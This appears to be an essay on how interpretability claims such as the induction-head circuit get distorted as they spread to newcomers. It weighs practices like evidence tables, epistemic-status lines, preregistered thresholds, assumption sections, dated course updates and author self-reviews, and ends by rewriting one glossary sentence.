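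Human experts needed 2.2 hours on average to check one project. The automated evaluator agreed with them more than 80 per cent of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45 per cent when it couldn't. The experts were three of the paper's authors, which makes the agreement less impressive, but the gap suggests that careful reading alone misses a lot.

So newcomers sometimes correct themselves, but nobody knows how often. Those who notice a mistake are also more likely to write about it than those who don't. Some of the people the Redwood researcher found confused were probably working researchers, which suggests that experience in the field doesn't always solve the problem.

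*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would replace the taught course with short research sprints and make the existing notebooks a prerequisite. Learners would start testing their own ideas sooner, which might expose some false beliefs. But they would go through the notebooks without ARENA's teaching assistants, whom participants praised for admitting the limits of their own understanding. Without that help, learners might build a project on a misreading that a good teacher could have corrected quickly.

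### Grading evidence and stating confidence

The table of evidence in the 2022 induction-heads paper is a good model for researchers, and making one takes little work because they already know which experiments they ran. Such tables have had mixed results in explainers. Transformer Math's page has a similar one, but under an overconfident subtitle. The tables help writers who look for the limits of a claim, but can't stop them from choosing a bolder headline.

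Many writers on LessWrong open a post with an "epistemic status" line, where they state how confident they are and why. In the post on induction-head confusion, the author uses this line to say that he is drawing on his own research and on conversations with other researchers, and that he speaks only for himself. The line takes a minute to write and helps readers decide how much weight to give a phrase such as "many people". But it applies to the whole post, so anyone who quotes a single sentence omits it.

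In his glossary, Nanda puts some of his doubts next to the claims. He calls the idea that a limited family of circuits can explain how neural networks learn "probably false", and writes that the idea of one feature per neuron seems "at best only slightly true for transformers". A writer who copies these sentences also copies the doubts, unless they delete words. But nobody seems to have tested whether readers remember such caveats. Nanda and Lieberum also labelled the claims in their post by confidence, and at least one caveat still disappeared when the post became a paper.

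Giving a mechanism and a behaviour separate names can keep a term's definition from changing. In the glossary, "induction circuit" means the two-head mechanism and "induction head" means a head with the right behaviour. The post on confusion instead distinguishes "mechanistic" from "behavioral" induction heads. Either pair works, but readers of both sources have to learn two sets of terms, and many other texts use a single term for the mechanism and the behaviour.

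McCann guarded against drift in the research itself by setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. One limited how far a written description of a small network's algorithm could differ from the network's actual behaviour. The difference was 1.74 times the limit, so McCann had to report a near miss instead of quietly relaxing the standard. Thresholds only help if the test is hard to pass, and McCann admits that the other three tests passed trivially when applied to the network that the description came from.

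### Marking sources and disclosing assumptions

Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey includes a diagram of the field that colours citations orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review. The colours take little effort to add and show newcomers that some well-known results never went through peer review. But publication status is a poor guide to how strong a claim is. Olsson and colleagues published their study as a web article, yet they graded their evidence more carefully than many peer-reviewed papers do. The colours also disappear when someone copies the text, and many colour-blind readers find orange and green hard to tell apart.

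Lin and Liu propose a more demanding practice for papers that make causal claims. The abstract would state that the claim is causal and name the supporting method. A numbered section would list the claim's assumptions and the reasons for believing each one. Authors would also test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what evidence would count against it. They would then discuss what remains of the conclusion if an important assumption fails.

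They apply this to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. The paper's abstract would state that the causal claim depends on the circuit being complete and on patches not activating routes the model doesn't normally use. The main text would add the assumption that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour of interest. Someone writing an explainer could then take the conditions from the abstract instead of working them out from the methods.

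The proposal would take up space in papers and add to reviewers' work. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty checklists. Authors could also avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. That wouldn't be a bad outcome, since a paper that reports only a correlation should not imply causation.

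None of the papers in Lin and Liu's audits has a dedicated section on its assumptions. The audits do provide a little evidence that methodological criticism can change how researchers write. Under the stricter of their two counting rules, two of the seven papers on activation patching treated a validation score as causal support, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to published warnings about misleading patches. They may be right, but the samples are tiny, the coders mostly read abstracts, and some of the seven papers may be the ones that gave the warnings.

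### Dated courses and published self-reviews

ARENA's staff write that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months, and they planned to hire someone in 2026 to keep the material current. They have also moved the course to a new website. The old pages remain online so that links still work, but ARENA no longer updates them. This is reasonable as long as each old page has a notice that a newer version exists, because people will still find the old pages through old blog posts and search results.

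A date helps a reader judge whether a lesson could include a later correction, but it doesn't show which parts have changed. Most of the changes ARENA lists for 2026 are new topics, such as linear probes and attribution graphs, so a newly updated course could still describe induction heads as it did in 2022. A list of changed claims would be more useful than a date, though it takes more work. The change log Olsson and colleagues keep with their paper is a good example, because it shows where the backwards definition of prefix matching came from.

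Duplicate copies make updates harder because each correction has to be made in both places. Nanda keeps the main version of his glossary on another website and describes the copy on his own site as a "janky HTML dump". Readers who arrive through a link may not know that there are two versions.

A good correction can be simple. One commenter under the 2022 grokking post had argued that phase changes were a side effect of a particular training method. In January 2023, he added a dated note above his argument, where readers will see it first. In it, he said he no longer thought the argument was accurate and explained which assumption had failed.

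In a self-review, an author can say that people draw the wrong lesson from a correct result, which a correction usually can't do. Nanda, for example, had no error to retract when he wrote that people overrate the grokking paper. He wrote this for LessWrong's review, and conferences could invite similar self-reviews a few years after publication. Each would take an author an hour or two and be a little embarrassing to write. However, Nanda's self-review is a comment under the original post, so people who go straight to the published paper probably won't see it. More of them would find it if the top of the post and the paper's web page linked to it.

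No one has shown that any of these practices changes what readers believe. Most of them also depend on something outside the sentence containing the claim, such as a table, a colour or a comment, and people can easily copy the sentence without it. It is therefore safest to state the most important limit in the sentence itself.

### One sentence, rewritten

Nanda's glossary lists the induction circuit among "well understood circuits". It describes a circuit "in generative language models" in which a previous-token head and an induction head combine to detect and continue repeated sequences. The description of the two heads is accurate, but it covers language models in general, while researchers traced this circuit in very small ones. A better version would be:

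"In small transformers without MLPs, a previous-token head and an induction head together continue repeated text; larger models contain heads that behave similarly."

This is slightly shorter than Nanda's description. It names the models in which researchers found the two-head mechanism and claims only similar behaviour in larger ones, which separates the two definitions. It leaves out "well understood" because the standard explanation accounts for only part of what the heads do, even in small models.

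The sentence also leaves out in-context learning. A writer could explain why induction heads matter by adding, "In those small models, they seem to account for most of the improvement in predictions over the course of a text."
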